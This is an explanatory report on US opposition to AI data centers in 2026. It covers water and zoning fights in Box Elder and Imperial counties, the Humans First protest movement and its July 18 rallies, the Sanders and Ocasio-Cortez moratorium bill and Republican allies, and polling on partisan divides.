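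Palandjian answered that the ranch can already divert 1,712 acre-feet and that very little of it leaves the property. If so, returning the 725 acre-feet that Stratos doesn't consume would help the lake. But if the ranch has not been using its full share, or if much of its irrigation water seeps toward the lake, the lake could end up with less. Utah's water officials can check how much the ranch has consumed before they rule on the application.

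Critics also doubt that 987 acre-feet of water would be enough. If the power plants ran at full output all year, that would allow about 5 gallons per megawatt-hour, including water for the computers. Ben Abbott, an ecologist who runs the nonprofit Grow the Flow, told KSL that even with gas engines, this would be 10 to 100 times more water-efficient than today's top-performing plants. With combined-cycle plants, which use waste heat to make steam and generate more power, he said it "just isn't in the realm of reality".

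The project's water use is hard to judge from the application. KSL describes the power plants as combined-cycle, but the engineering report filed with the application describes reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines and can shed heat through radiators. Palandjian has promised to publish the project's water use every year under a new Utah law. Those figures would reveal an underestimate, but only after the data centers were running.

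On December 2 the commission banned large data centers in the unincorporated parts of the county. New ones must use less than 10 MW of power and less than 10 acre-feet of water a year, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. Stratos is exempt, although it would use about 100 times the new water limit and 750 times the power limit. Perry, who leaves office in January, said he would have preferred "a law like this in place years ago".

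### The Imperial County lawsuits

Imperial County, on the Mexican border, has about 180,000 residents and some of the highest unemployment in California. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, a company run by Sebastian Rucci, wants to build the state's largest data center there, a 330 MW complex of about 950,000 square feet. The 75-acre site is next to hundreds of homes, according to E&E News' *Huge data center project advances in Southern California*.

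On April 7, after four hours of public testimony, the county supervisors voted 4–1 to merge the site's five parcels. County planners called this the only step where officials had discretion, according to KPBS's *Imperial County supervisors clear path for massive data center complex* (2026). They treated the rest of the project as allowed by right, so it needed no review under the California Environmental Quality Act. Opponents feared the project would harm health and the environment. The city of Imperial had sued the county in December 2025 to force a review, and the Sierra Club joined the case in May 2026.

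Water became a bigger issue in June. Rucci had promised for months to cool the data center with recycled wastewater from nearby cities, and his law firm wrote on its website in February that the project "does not touch a single drop of the Colorado River". After two cities in the region turned the company down, it sued the Imperial Irrigation District, the public water and power utility, for 260 million gallons of river water a year, according to KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit* (2026). That month, voters also rejected a candidate for the irrigation district's board who had data center backing, according to Suzuki's *Imperial County voters reject data center-backed candidate for water and power utility* (2026).

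The supervisors changed course on June 16, unanimously adopting a 45-day moratorium, and in July they extended it by ten and a half months. Rucci sued, arguing that the county had shown no real emergency. The county court agreed in August and set the moratorium aside. Dodd (2026) explains in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* that California requires evidence of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that the county hadn't provided enough.

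The developer then lost the larger case on September 9, when Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the April approval and found that officials had illegally shielded the complex from environmental review, according to *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026). The county must now study the whole project in one environmental impact report before approving any part of it.

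The city of Calexico banned data centers on September 17. On October 6 the Imperial County supervisors reinstated a temporary freeze, and two of them were pressing for a special election on data centers (Suzuki, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*). These actions did not decide whether the company has a right to the river water.

Imperial and Box Elder counties both approved a project quickly and then restricted later ones, but only opponents in Imperial stopped the original project, at least for now. The main difference was that California law let them challenge the missing environmental review, while opponents in Box Elder were still arguing about whether they could hold a vote.

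### Whether other users take far more

Developers often answer complaints about water by pointing out that farms, golf courses and power plants use more. Palandjian compared Stratos's water use to that of one golf course in southern Utah. Rucci's company compared its project's use to that of a 160-acre farm and said the project would need only 0.03% of the Imperial Valley's water, according to *California's largest AI data center project suing for access* (Tom's Hardware).

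Those comparisons use a slightly higher figure of 287 million gallons a year, or about 880 acre-feet. Spread over 160 acres, that is 5.5 acre-feet per acre. At that rate, the 260 million gallons in the lawsuit, about 800 acre-feet, would irrigate roughly 145 acres. The rate comes from the developer, but it is plausible for a desert where crops grow for most of the year.

| Compared with | The 260 million gallons equal |
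|---|---|
| All water supplied to the Imperial Valley | about 0.03% |
| Local farmland, at the developer's irrigation rate | 145 acres |
| Water used by county residents | 7,300 people's use, or 4% of the population's |
| Cooling 330 MW entirely by evaporation | about a quarter of the water needed |

The last row suggests that the data center would either run well below full power, use little evaporative cooling for much of the year, or need more water from another source.

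The developers' argument is strong for the country as a whole. The 0.03% figure implies that the Imperial Valley gets about 2.9 million acre-feet of water a year, which is as much as around 500 data centers would use at 5 million gallons a day each. California has 286 data centers, and most use far less than 5 million gallons a day. Even if they all used that much, they would need only a little over half of the water that goes to this one farming valley.

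Annual totals of water use don't reflect the cost of delivering water when demand is highest, though. Data centers need the most water on hot days, when everyone else does too, and a city has to build pipes and treatment plants for that peak. A research team led by Shaolei Ren estimates that the upgrades could cost $10–58 billion nationwide, according to Inside Climate News' *California Will Soon Have More Than 300 Data Centers*. Ren puts the cost for California's planned data centers at $200–800 million.

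The argument is weaker in Imperial County but still partly holds. Farmers there hold some of the oldest legal claims to the Colorado River, so the county has a lot of water, but most of it is already committed. The supply may also shrink. In August a state appeals court considered a geothermal and lithium project that the county had approved near the Salton Sea. CEQA Developments reports that the court found no substantial evidence that the irrigation district could supply enough water for the project's 50-year life. The county's study also hadn't adequately discussed how to deal with possible cuts to the river supply.

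Although the water supply is uncertain, the data center would use only a small share of it, and farming would remain by far the largest use. Tom's Hardware mentions a fear that the data center could eliminate hundreds or even thousands of jobs in farming and related businesses. Losses that large are hard to believe if the data center takes only as much water as one 160-acre farm. The fear would be more reasonable if the lawsuit succeeded and many other developers followed. Fadilpasic (2026), in *The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling*, reports that the company wants to combine the water rights of several plots of farmland, an approach other developers could try to copy.

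### Noise, air pollution and farmland

Data center noise comes mainly from cooling fans and chillers, which run day and night, and from generators. Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a fan is about 18 decibels quieter at 400 feet than at 50 feet. The sound drops more slowly close to a large building with long rows of fans. Standard decibel readings give little weight to low-pitched hums, which pass through walls more easily, so a site can meet a noise limit and still keep people awake.

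Nobody can measure the noise from Stratos or the Imperial project yet. In its court petition, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing lists setbacks, buffers around equipment, a sound berm (a bank of earth that blocks noise) and an offer to move the data center. The environmental report can estimate whether the berm and setbacks are enough for the hundreds of homes nearby, ideally with readings of existing noise at the closest houses.

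Air pollution from the generators depends on how often they run. The Imperial project would take its power from the grid and keep natural gas generators for emergencies. The first plan had 132 generators, and the developer says it has cut the number to 20. The Sierra Club and the City of Imperial argued in a September court filing that there was no credible evidence for the reduction. The original generators averaged 2.5 MW each, so 20 of the same size could supply only 50 MW, about 15% of the data center's power.

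The Sierra Club petition cites a preliminary cancer risk from the generators of above 10 in 1 million, meaning more than 10 extra cancers if a million people had the assumed exposure. The risk to any one person is small, and preliminary scores usually rest on cautious assumptions, but California regulators commonly treat 10 in 1 million as a reason to look more closely.

Stratos is a bigger concern because its gas plants would run all the time. Before the May vote, local radio station KVNU quoted a claim that they would emit more than all the cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles in Utah. That is a projection, and the first phase would be only a fifth of the planned capacity. In Texas, two environmental groups have sued Vantage and VoltaGrid for allegedly using fast-track permits meant for minor polluters, according to Law360's *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas*.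 The companies' projects would use as much power as about a fifth of San Antonio's homes.

The Imperial County project would directly displace little farmland, but its water use could take land out of production elsewhere. A state notice, Imperial County's *Lot Merger #00191 and vacation of Leimgruber Road* (2026), describes the site as previously disturbed agricultural and industrial land. At the developer's own irrigation rate, 75 acres of crops would use about 415 acre-feet of water a year, roughly half of what the developer wants. If the rest came from farms elsewhere, the project would take more land out of production than the site covers.

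### Jobs and tax revenue

Rucci has argued that the Imperial project would employ about 2,500 people during construction and 100 permanently, and raise tens of millions of dollars in taxes, according to Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze*. His company's petition also cites $2.95 billion in economic output for the county. Output is the total value of what businesses produce, so it can be much larger than the wages and taxes that stay in the county.

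Some residents told the supervisors in April that the area badly needed the economic boost. Most of the jobs would be in construction and would last only a few years. A hundred permanent jobs would help a poor county, though that is a small number for California's largest data center.

Job estimates for Stratos have varied more. In April, The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) mentioned 2,000 permanent jobs, but the October water application lists 4,850 employees, about 8% of Box Elder County's population. If Stratos employed as many people per megawatt as the Imperial project, it would have about 2,300 employees, much closer to the April figure. The higher number may be deliberately high, because the engineers used it to estimate the staff's water needs for showers and food service. MIDA has offered O'Leary Digital tax incentives, which would reduce the public revenue from the project.

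## The conservative day of protest called in June 2026

On June 18, 2026, a group called Humans First announced a "Nationwide Day of Protest" for July 18, with at least 13 rallies planned in Georgia, California, Texas, Florida and Virginia, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*. The group tried to turn fights against single projects, like those in Box Elder and Imperial counties, into a national movement led by conservatives. Anyone could come, but the group said it mainly wanted to rally conservatives, whose own president was promoting data center construction.

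### Amy Kremer and the origins of Humans First

The group's chair, Amy Kremer, is a Georgia activist and former flight attendant. In 2009 she organized some of the first protests of the Tea Party, a right-wing movement against taxes and what it saw as government overreach. She later founded several groups supporting Donald Trump and helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. *The right rises against data centers* (Plautz, 2026) reports that she denies taking part in the attack. She also represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, the Republican Party's governing body (Talcott, 2026, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*).

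Humans First was nonpartisan when it launched in March 2026. It had a left wing and a right wing, and Kremer led the right. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the group to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that researches AI risks and lobbies for AI regulation. Two people from CAIS incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026.

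That month, organizers at a meeting in a New York church promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. Spitfire News reported that the audience seemed to lean liberal. In April the group relaunched as purely conservative, with Kremer in charge. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said that the cross-party version had been a great idea in theory, but that the left and right work and talk too differently. Joe Allen, a former contributor to Steve Bannon's *War Room* show who had helped conceive the group, left because of the split.

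Most of the staff and advisers hired since then come from Trump's campaigns or his first administration. The spokesman, Chris Barron, spoke for Trump's 2016 campaign in the media. Cathy Latham, the Texas director, signed documents falsely certifying that Trump had won Georgia in 2020.

Humans First's funding is harder to trace. CAIS lent the group money to get started, and in August Kremer told Transformer that the group had not repaid it. She wouldn't say how much it was, and the group didn't answer a question about other funders. CAIS received more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs the foundation, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

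Kremer says Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz and that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years. Even if both claims are true, a loan from an organization that Moskovitz's foundation helped fund is an indirect link. Its importance depends largely on the size of the loan.

Critics on the right used this history against Humans First. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls the group "astroturf", a campaign that poses as a grassroots movement while hidden sponsors run it. The day after the July protest was announced, Berrien pointed out in *Fake MAGA?* that the group used Action Network, an organizing platform for progressive causes, and that some of its organizers came from the left. Those organizers seem to have joined during the group's cross-party phase, although the left wing had not fully separated by August.

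The charge is partly right about how the national group began, but it applies less to the people who later protested, many of whom were already fighting a local project. The pledge is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Humans First serves Moskovitz's interests, since he has invested in Anthropic, one of the companies whose money the group told politicians to refuse.

### The group's argument against data centers

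Humans First opens *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* by accusing AI companies of imposing data centers on communities without their consent, through backroom deals, shell companies and nondisclosure agreements. The group also objects to the facilities' water, energy and land use and their noise and air pollution, and considers the facilities a national security risk. It presents a community's right to fight for transparency and protect its resources as a conservative value.

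Kremer blames her own party's leaders as well as the companies. In her June statement, she said politicians in Washington were "doing the bidding of big tech and big AI billionaires" and ignoring the conservative base. In an earlier op-ed, Kremer (2026) praised Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn as two of the few willing to stand up to the industry. After the June statement, she told Transformer that technology companies had "bought off" officials all the way down to county commissions.

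The complaint about secrecy is well founded, since local officials often sign nondisclosure agreements. But signing one doesn't show that a company bought the official. Commissioners may want the jobs and tax revenue, or they may believe that landowners have a right to build, as the Box Elder County commissioners said they did.

Humans First also treats opposition to data centers as a way into a larger fight over AI. It lists mass surveillance, job losses, harm to children and "existential risk", the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its own future, among the stakes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Kremer led a letter in May from more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asking the president to require testing and approval of the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Trump later signed a weaker oversight order, which Kremer still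 called a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026).

Most opponents have other priorities. When Gallup asked for their reasons, they mentioned water, energy and other resources far more often than AI. Campaigning against data centers may therefore help Humans First reach people who would not come to a rally about AI safety, but those people may not support its other demands.

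### The separate demonstrations of June 27

Before July 18, another movement, No Data Centers, was coordinating protests every other Saturday at 10 a.m. One was on June 27, when opponents also marched in Vancouver. The People Dissent's *Show Up. Speak Out* (2026), an activist newsletter, describes the movement as grassroots and nonpartisan. People in any city could add their own demonstration to its map.

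Reuters described July 18 as the first nationwide effort of its kind. That depends on whether a shared timetable and map count as a nationwide effort. The two days can't be compared in size without a count of places or people for June 27.

No Data Centers got far less attention than Humans First, whose well-known leader and surprising political identity made a better story for national reporters. On June 27 it also competed with All of Us, a much broader national mobilization organized by the protest group 50501 and others. Regular local protests may still be more useful to residents whose council takes several meetings to reach a decision.

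### What happened on July 18

The 13 rallies in five states grew to 142 in 42 states within a month, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). Texas had 18, Georgia 11 and California eight, with seven each in Pennsylvania, Florida and Indiana. The other 36 states averaged just over two each. Georgia's count stands out because the state, where Kremer lives, has little more than a third of Texas's population.

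Nobody had a national head count on the day. Barron said Humans First was "thrilled with the turnout", but local organizers told Reuters that attendance fell short of expectations in some rural areas and in large cities such as Atlanta. Steidler's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* is a critic's account of the protest in Charles Town, West Virginia. He found two activists there at the start and no more than 15 when he left about half an hour later. There was no event in nearby Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the industry.

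| Protest | Reported attendance | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, Georgia | About 12 | A volunteer at the event |
| Tyler, Texas | About 12 | Reuters |
| Charles Town, West Virginia | 12–15 | Steidler |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | More than 30 | Transformer |
| Imperial County, California | About 50 | A local organizer |

These five protests drew about 120 people in total, an average of 24. If that was typical, about 3,400 people took part nationwide. This estimate is very rough, because the five are not a random sample and a few large rallies elsewhere could raise the total considerably. But it suggests thousands of protesters rather than tens of thousands.

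Conditions that day probably kept some people away. It was over 100 degrees Fahrenheit in Imperial County, and Kenilworth had wildfire smoke and flash floods. Another national protest campaign, Good Trouble Lives On, held events that weekend and may have drawn away some people on the left.

A count of events mainly shows how widely opposition has spread. In 142 places, often in states that Republicans dominate, at least one person was apparently willing to organize something. That is useful evidence, because a national group can't easily create local organizers in a month. But the count treats a protest by a dozen people in Tyler the same as one by 50 in Imperial County, and it doesn't distinguish new activism from existing campaigns that added their protest to the group's list. And 142 is not a large number by the standards of American protest in 2026, since The People Dissent listed more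 than 1,500 protests, rallies and vigils on all subjects for one week in June.

Existing local opposition, as in Kenilworth, helps explain how the list could grow so fast. Spitfire News reported that the borough of 8,500 people had approved a $1.8 billion data center and that residents were already protesting against the developer, CoreWeave, at council meetings. One of them, Renee Spaziani, helped organize the July 18 event after seeing an ad on Facebook. She learned of Kremer's role in the January 6 rally only that day, from a journalist. Other protesters knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

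The crowd there included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties. In Charles Town, one protester chanted "No GOP data centers" and another wore a shirt for a Democratic candidate. The leaders of Humans First are clearly conservative, but reports from individual protests don't show that most participants were. Steidler confused the two groups in concluding that there was no evidence Humans First was conservative. Barron later answered complaints about liberals with anti-Trump signs by saying that Trump's movement had always tried to convert people into Republican voters.

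Accounts of single protests also drew opposite conclusions about the whole day. Steidler thought the group was off to a slow start at best. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, which covered the Kenilworth protest, described signs of a possible "sea change" in American politics. A protest of a dozen people in one town, or a few dozen in another, can't support such a broad conclusion.

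The low turnout is consistent with the polls, in which most Trump voters opposed a data center near home. Answering a survey takes a few minutes, and most people never go to a protest. Opponents have turned out in much larger numbers when officials were about to make a decision. More than 350 people attended the Lysander town board meeting in May, about three times as many as all five protests in the table combined. For someone with a project nearby, attending a hearing is probably a better use of time than attending a national rally.

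### Why the organizers don't want a moratorium

The protesters' demands were milder than the slogans on their signs. Organizers from the groups involved wanted an open approval process, protection for local resources and health, benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises. All of these demands assume that companies will keep building data centers.

Kremer and some of the organizers told Reuters that they didn't support moratoriums like New York's, and Humans First rules out a national one on its website. The group calls itself "pro-innovation" and argues that communities should be able to protect themselves. A national moratorium would not fit that principle well, because it would block data centers even in towns that wanted them. Kremer may also have a political reason for not supporting one. The best-known bill for a national moratorium came from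 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and supporting it would make it harder for Kremer to win over Trump.

But the principle doesn't settle whether to support a state moratorium. Humans First says Americans have a right to protect "their community and their state", and a temporary state halt is one way to do that. If people object that a moratorium lets a state overrule towns that want a data center, they should also object when a state forces one on a town that doesn't want it.

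Humans First is also more cautious than many of the people it wants to lead. Most Republican voters in Heatmap's May survey supported a national moratorium. Transformer found that the Kenilworth protesters shared one goal, to stop data center development now. The group can attract people like them with a general call to protest, but it would be harder for the two sides to agree on a bill.

### What Humans First did after July

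By August, conservative outlets had disavowed the group. *AI scrambles the political map* (Axios, 2026) quoted a source familiar with the administration as saying that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". Barron remained confident that Trump would come to understand what his base wanted. Kremer was meeting members of Congress and said the group would begin training local organizers more deliberately.

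In September, Humans First copied a Tea Party tactic by sending a bus around the country. The "Data Center Revolt" tour began in Texas on September 12, less than two months before the midterm elections, and passed through several closely contested states. It stopped in Lincoln, Illinois (Raju, 2026, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*). Its stop in Brigham City, Utah, on September 30 was its 29th in 19 days, according to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*.

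Brigham City is in Box Elder County, where O'Leary Digital plans to build the Stratos project. Kylie Kremer, a senior adviser to the group, posed with a cardboard cutout of Kevin O'Leary and said small towns often couldn't afford to fight such companies. But she also said, "we're not even anti-data center", and Latham talked more about public involvement in general than about Stratos. Paul Palandjian, the developer's chief executive, agreed that public opinion mattered. He said ranchers, commissioners and people connected with the project had received threats of violence, which he blamed on misinformation.

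Kylie Kremer told KSL that the tour was meant to give people hope, and pointed to places where voters had removed local officials. Two Box Elder County commissioners had lost their primaries three months before the bus arrived there.

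## How far left and right agree

Kremer and her conservative allies share several complaints about data centers with politicians they otherwise oppose. By November 2026, a few prominent people on both sides were calling for a national moratorium, but they disagreed about what should end it. Polls also found that Democratic voters opposed data centers more strongly than Republican voters did.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

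Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on March 25, 2026. The Senate text covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also covers sites above 20 MW that have liquid cooling or server racks that use very large amounts of power. Construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed", so companies would have to stop projects already under way.

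The halt would last until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses
- new data centers don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject a data center
- data centers get no government subsidies and create union jobs

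Meeting all of these conditions could take years, if it is possible at all, but Congress could end the halt early by passing a new law. The list is probably more useful as a statement of what the sponsors want in return for letting construction resume.

The bill would also ban exports of computer chips and related hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so at first the ban would cover most of the world. The sponsors see the ban as a way to stop a global race to build AI, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office. Sanders said the country could not let "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of its economy and democracy. Ocasio-Cortez's reasons included government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills, all of which she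 blamed on the lack of federal AI law.

LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill since it was referred to committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). All nine were Democrats, and they and Ocasio-Cortez made up less than 5% of the party's House members.

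The bill's prospects improved when Democrats won both chambers in November. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that on November 17, several House Democrats and two newly elected members urged Congress to pass it. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the main House committee considering the bill, had called for a national moratorium in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But the bill will expire with the current Congress in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

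### Bannon, Hawley and other Republicans

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, sided with Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez on AI and data centers despite disagreeing with them on issues such as immigration. The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers* reports that he considers this the "defining issue" of the future. Like Sanders, Bannon has attacked AI as a threat to working people, according to Axios.

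Their agreement extends beyond data centers to AI models. The letter to Trump that Bannon signed in May asked for testing and approval of the most powerful models before release. That is close to the first condition in Sanders's bill, but the bill would apply to AI products in general.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri went further than other elected Republicans. In November he became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, according to *Josh Hawley*, VoteWiser's page of news about him. He put the moratorium on a list of things to do before Republicans lost their Senate majority, along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax.

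A spokesperson said Hawley's moratorium would last until Congress passed "a bill of rights" guaranteeing taxpayers that their rates would not rise. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want that guarantee and more, so the three could vote for the same halt and then disagree about when to end it.

Hawley had already worked with Democrats on electricity costs. In February he and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced a bill that would require data centers to have their own power source, so that other customers would not pay for it. "American families should not have to shoulder the burden," Hawley said, as quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026).

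Other Republicans supported measures short of a federal halt. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because people in his state were "on fire" about data centers. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a "pause" in August and lost in November. Sam Chen, a Republican strategist, told Politico that candidates could break with Trump to show voters they were "not a puppet". This electoral reason for changing position doesn't make their positions insincere.

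Left and right agree that data centers should pay their own way, but passing a law has not been easy. In September, Democratic Senator Martin Heinrich blocked the House-passed Ratepayer Protection Act, saying it didn't go far enough, and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*.

On November 9, the Senate voted 73–25 to start debate on a larger energy bill with a provision that would make developers cover the power and grid costs of their data centers. At least 21 of the 25 opponents were Democrats, according to *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026). That title is misleading because the bill would also speed up federal approvals for major energy and infrastructure projects, and a senator could vote no for that reason while still wanting data centers to pay. Many Democrats also voted yes, so the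 vote is better evidence of cooperation than of a party split over who should pay.

### Montgomery County, Missouri

Conservative politicians and their voters can also disagree with each other, as they did in Montgomery County. In May 2026, Governor Mike Kehoe announced Google's $15 billion project there, in New Florence, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. A White House social media account highlighted the "thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent jobs" the project could bring.

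In February, Preserve Montgomery County, a group of residents and property owners, filed a lawsuit over Amazon's neighboring project, according to *Judge dismisses state from Montgomery County data center lawsuit* (Shiner, 2026). Sabrina Cope, one of the group's organizers, told Heatmap that the county had "voted red since I can't even remember" but that people in both parties were upset.

Kehoe also supported the Amazon project despite the lawsuit. He attended its groundbreaking on June 15, and his office said Amazon would spend about $10 billion, including millions on infrastructure and other local projects (Sanders, 2026, *Kehoe*).

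In September a judge removed the state from the case but let the residents' group continue its challenge. Columbia Missourian's *Advocacy group can continue to challenge data centers* (2026) reported that Google and Amazon were by then building on a total of 1,900 acres, nearly three square miles, on opposite sides of Interstate 70. The case had not stopped construction or deterred Amazon from expanding. On October 22 an Amazon representative told the county commissioners that the company planned up to 15 more buildings on as much as 890 acres at a separate site. Houston (2026), in *Amazon plans to expand Montgomery County data center sites*, shows a cement truck at the first site that day.

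People in the area often complained about a lack of information. In neighboring Warren County, Änna Farrar, who runs a home daycare, did her own research while the children napped. Belleau (2026) found in *Residents fill information gaps as data centers come knocking* that many Missouri communities had many unanswered questions.

The Montgomery County case shows that people in a strongly Republican area will fight a project their own party supports. It doesn't show how many of them agree with the lawsuit, since a few property owners can bring one. There is evidence from elsewhere that conservative opposition can also persuade local officials. *De l'opposition d'extrême-droite aux data centers en Amérique* (Guillaud, 2026), a French summary of reporting by *WIRED*, describes restrictions on data centers in Hill County, Texas, which is very conservative.

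### Shared complaints and different remedies

The two sides agree most about what is wrong. Both object to higher bills, secret negotiations and the power of large technology companies. Sanders talks about "oligarchs" and Kremer about "big AI billionaires". In Georgia, Kremer's home state, Democratic Senator Raphael Warnock called for a statewide moratorium in August. Newsweek reports that his plan would exempt only projects that meet several conditions, including having no nondisclosure agreements. Humans First also opposes these agreements.

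Voters in general have similar worries. A July survey of 2,202 registered voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) found that 77% were concerned about higher electricity bills. The same share was concerned about deals made without public input and about subsidies of unknown cost, according to ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026). If about 45% of registered voters are Republican or lean Republican, at least roughly half of that group must be concerned about bills, even if every other voter is too.

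Every concern on ARI's list got at least 73%, including noise, even though most people have never heard a data center. The survey is good evidence that these concerns are widespread, but it doesn't show which ones would change how people vote.

Politicians and activists differ more on what to do:

| Issue | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Conservative critics |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | National, until Congress passes broad AI laws | Hawley wants a national one until a law protects ratepayers; Marshall supports local ones; Humans First opposes a national one |
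| Who decides | Congress, then affected communities | Mostly towns, counties and states |
| Climate | New data centers must not make climate change worse | Hawley's stated condition covers only rates |
| Unions | New data centers must create union jobs | Organizers of the July 18 protests wanted union jobs; Hawley's condition doesn't mention them |
| Trump | A political opponent | For Humans First, an ally to persuade |

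The disagreement about climate could split the alliance when a specific project is proposed. A data center with its own gas-fired power plant might satisfy Hawley, because it would not need to buy power that other customers use, but the plant would probably violate the climate condition in Sanders's bill.

Voters overall supported data centers that run on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those that run on fossil fuels by 16 points, according to Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026). Climate Power campaigns for clean energy. Its summary doesn't divide these results by party, so they don't show whether Republicans share this preference.

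Polls also seem to conflict on whether Congress should be involved. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found in the summer that most voters didn't want a data center nearby but didn't want Congress involved either. In Heatmap's May poll, most Republicans supported a national moratorium, which would almost certainly require Congress to act. Some people may support a pause without considering who would impose it. Climate Power found that 66% of voters trusted their governor to protect communities from data centers, compared with 48% for Democrats in Congress and 44% for the Trump administration. A state moratorium may therefore be easier for both sides to accept.

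Conservatives are also more likely to see competition with China as a reason to keep building. In June, the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights asked whether that competition was more important than the strain data centers cause. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 41% saying it was and 44% saying it did not justify the strain. Harris voters rejected the argument by 63% to 19%.

The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that "a coalition demanding accountability" is not the same as one ready to stop construction nationally. His distinction fits Congress, where rules on costs have far more support than a halt. But majorities of voters in both parties told Heatmap they wanted a pause.

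### Whether voters are united

In January, Public First's poll for Politico found little difference between the parties: 33% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 26% of Trump voters. The gap had grown from 7 points to 20 by July, when 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters were opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

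BTW Media reports that support fell in both groups, from 36% to 22% among Harris voters and from 45% to 34% among Trump voters. Harris voters went from an almost even split to clear opposition, while Trump voters went from clear support to an even split. The share of Trump voters on neither side grew by 4 points.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the wider gap. If each group had about 700 people in each survey, chance could produce a change of around 7 points, but the gap grew by 13. Other polls also found more opposition among Democrats:

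| Poll on local data centers (2026) | Democrats or Harris voters opposed | Republicans or Trump voters opposed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, January | 33% | 26% | 7 |
| Change Research, April | 73–76% | 53–55% | 18–23 |
| Heatmap, May | 78% | 63% | 15 |
| Public First, July | 53% | 33% | 20 |

The partisan gap may not have widened everywhere. In Change Research's polls, Republican-leaning voters were already 23 points more likely than Democratic-leaning voters to support data centers nationally in December 2025. By April 2026, the difference was between 23 and 29 points. In Heatmap's surveys, net support fell by 23 to 35 points among Republicans between February and August, and by 36 points among all voters. Republicans' support therefore fell less than other voters' did, but possibly only slightly.

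In September, a survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, seemed to give a different picture. It found growing concern about AI's environmental effects, and PBS News published this finding under a headline that called Republicans and Democrats "unified".

Both polls can be right, partly because their questions were about different things. Someone can worry about AI's effect on the environment and still accept a nearby data center for the jobs or tax revenue. Two parties can also be united in their opposition but differ in how strongly they feel. In Heatmap's August survey, for example, both parties were clearly opposed, but their net support differed by 32 points.

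Trump voters were evenly split on local data centers in Public First's July poll, so the results don't support the claim that voters in both parties reject them. However, the poll let people take neither side, which usually lowers opposition. Voters in both parties did move in the same direction. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, describe attitudes as both more negative and more polarized.

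Trump may be one reason Democrats moved faster. A February poll in *What do people know about data centers* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) found that people's views changed when they heard a project was associated with him. He has kept that association in the news, writing that opponents "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to Novara Media's *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents* (2026).

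But party loyalty can't explain the whole trend, because Trump's own voters became less supportive of data centers as he promoted them. More likely, concerns about bills, resources and secrecy reduced support in both groups, and dislike of Trump reduced it further among Democrats.

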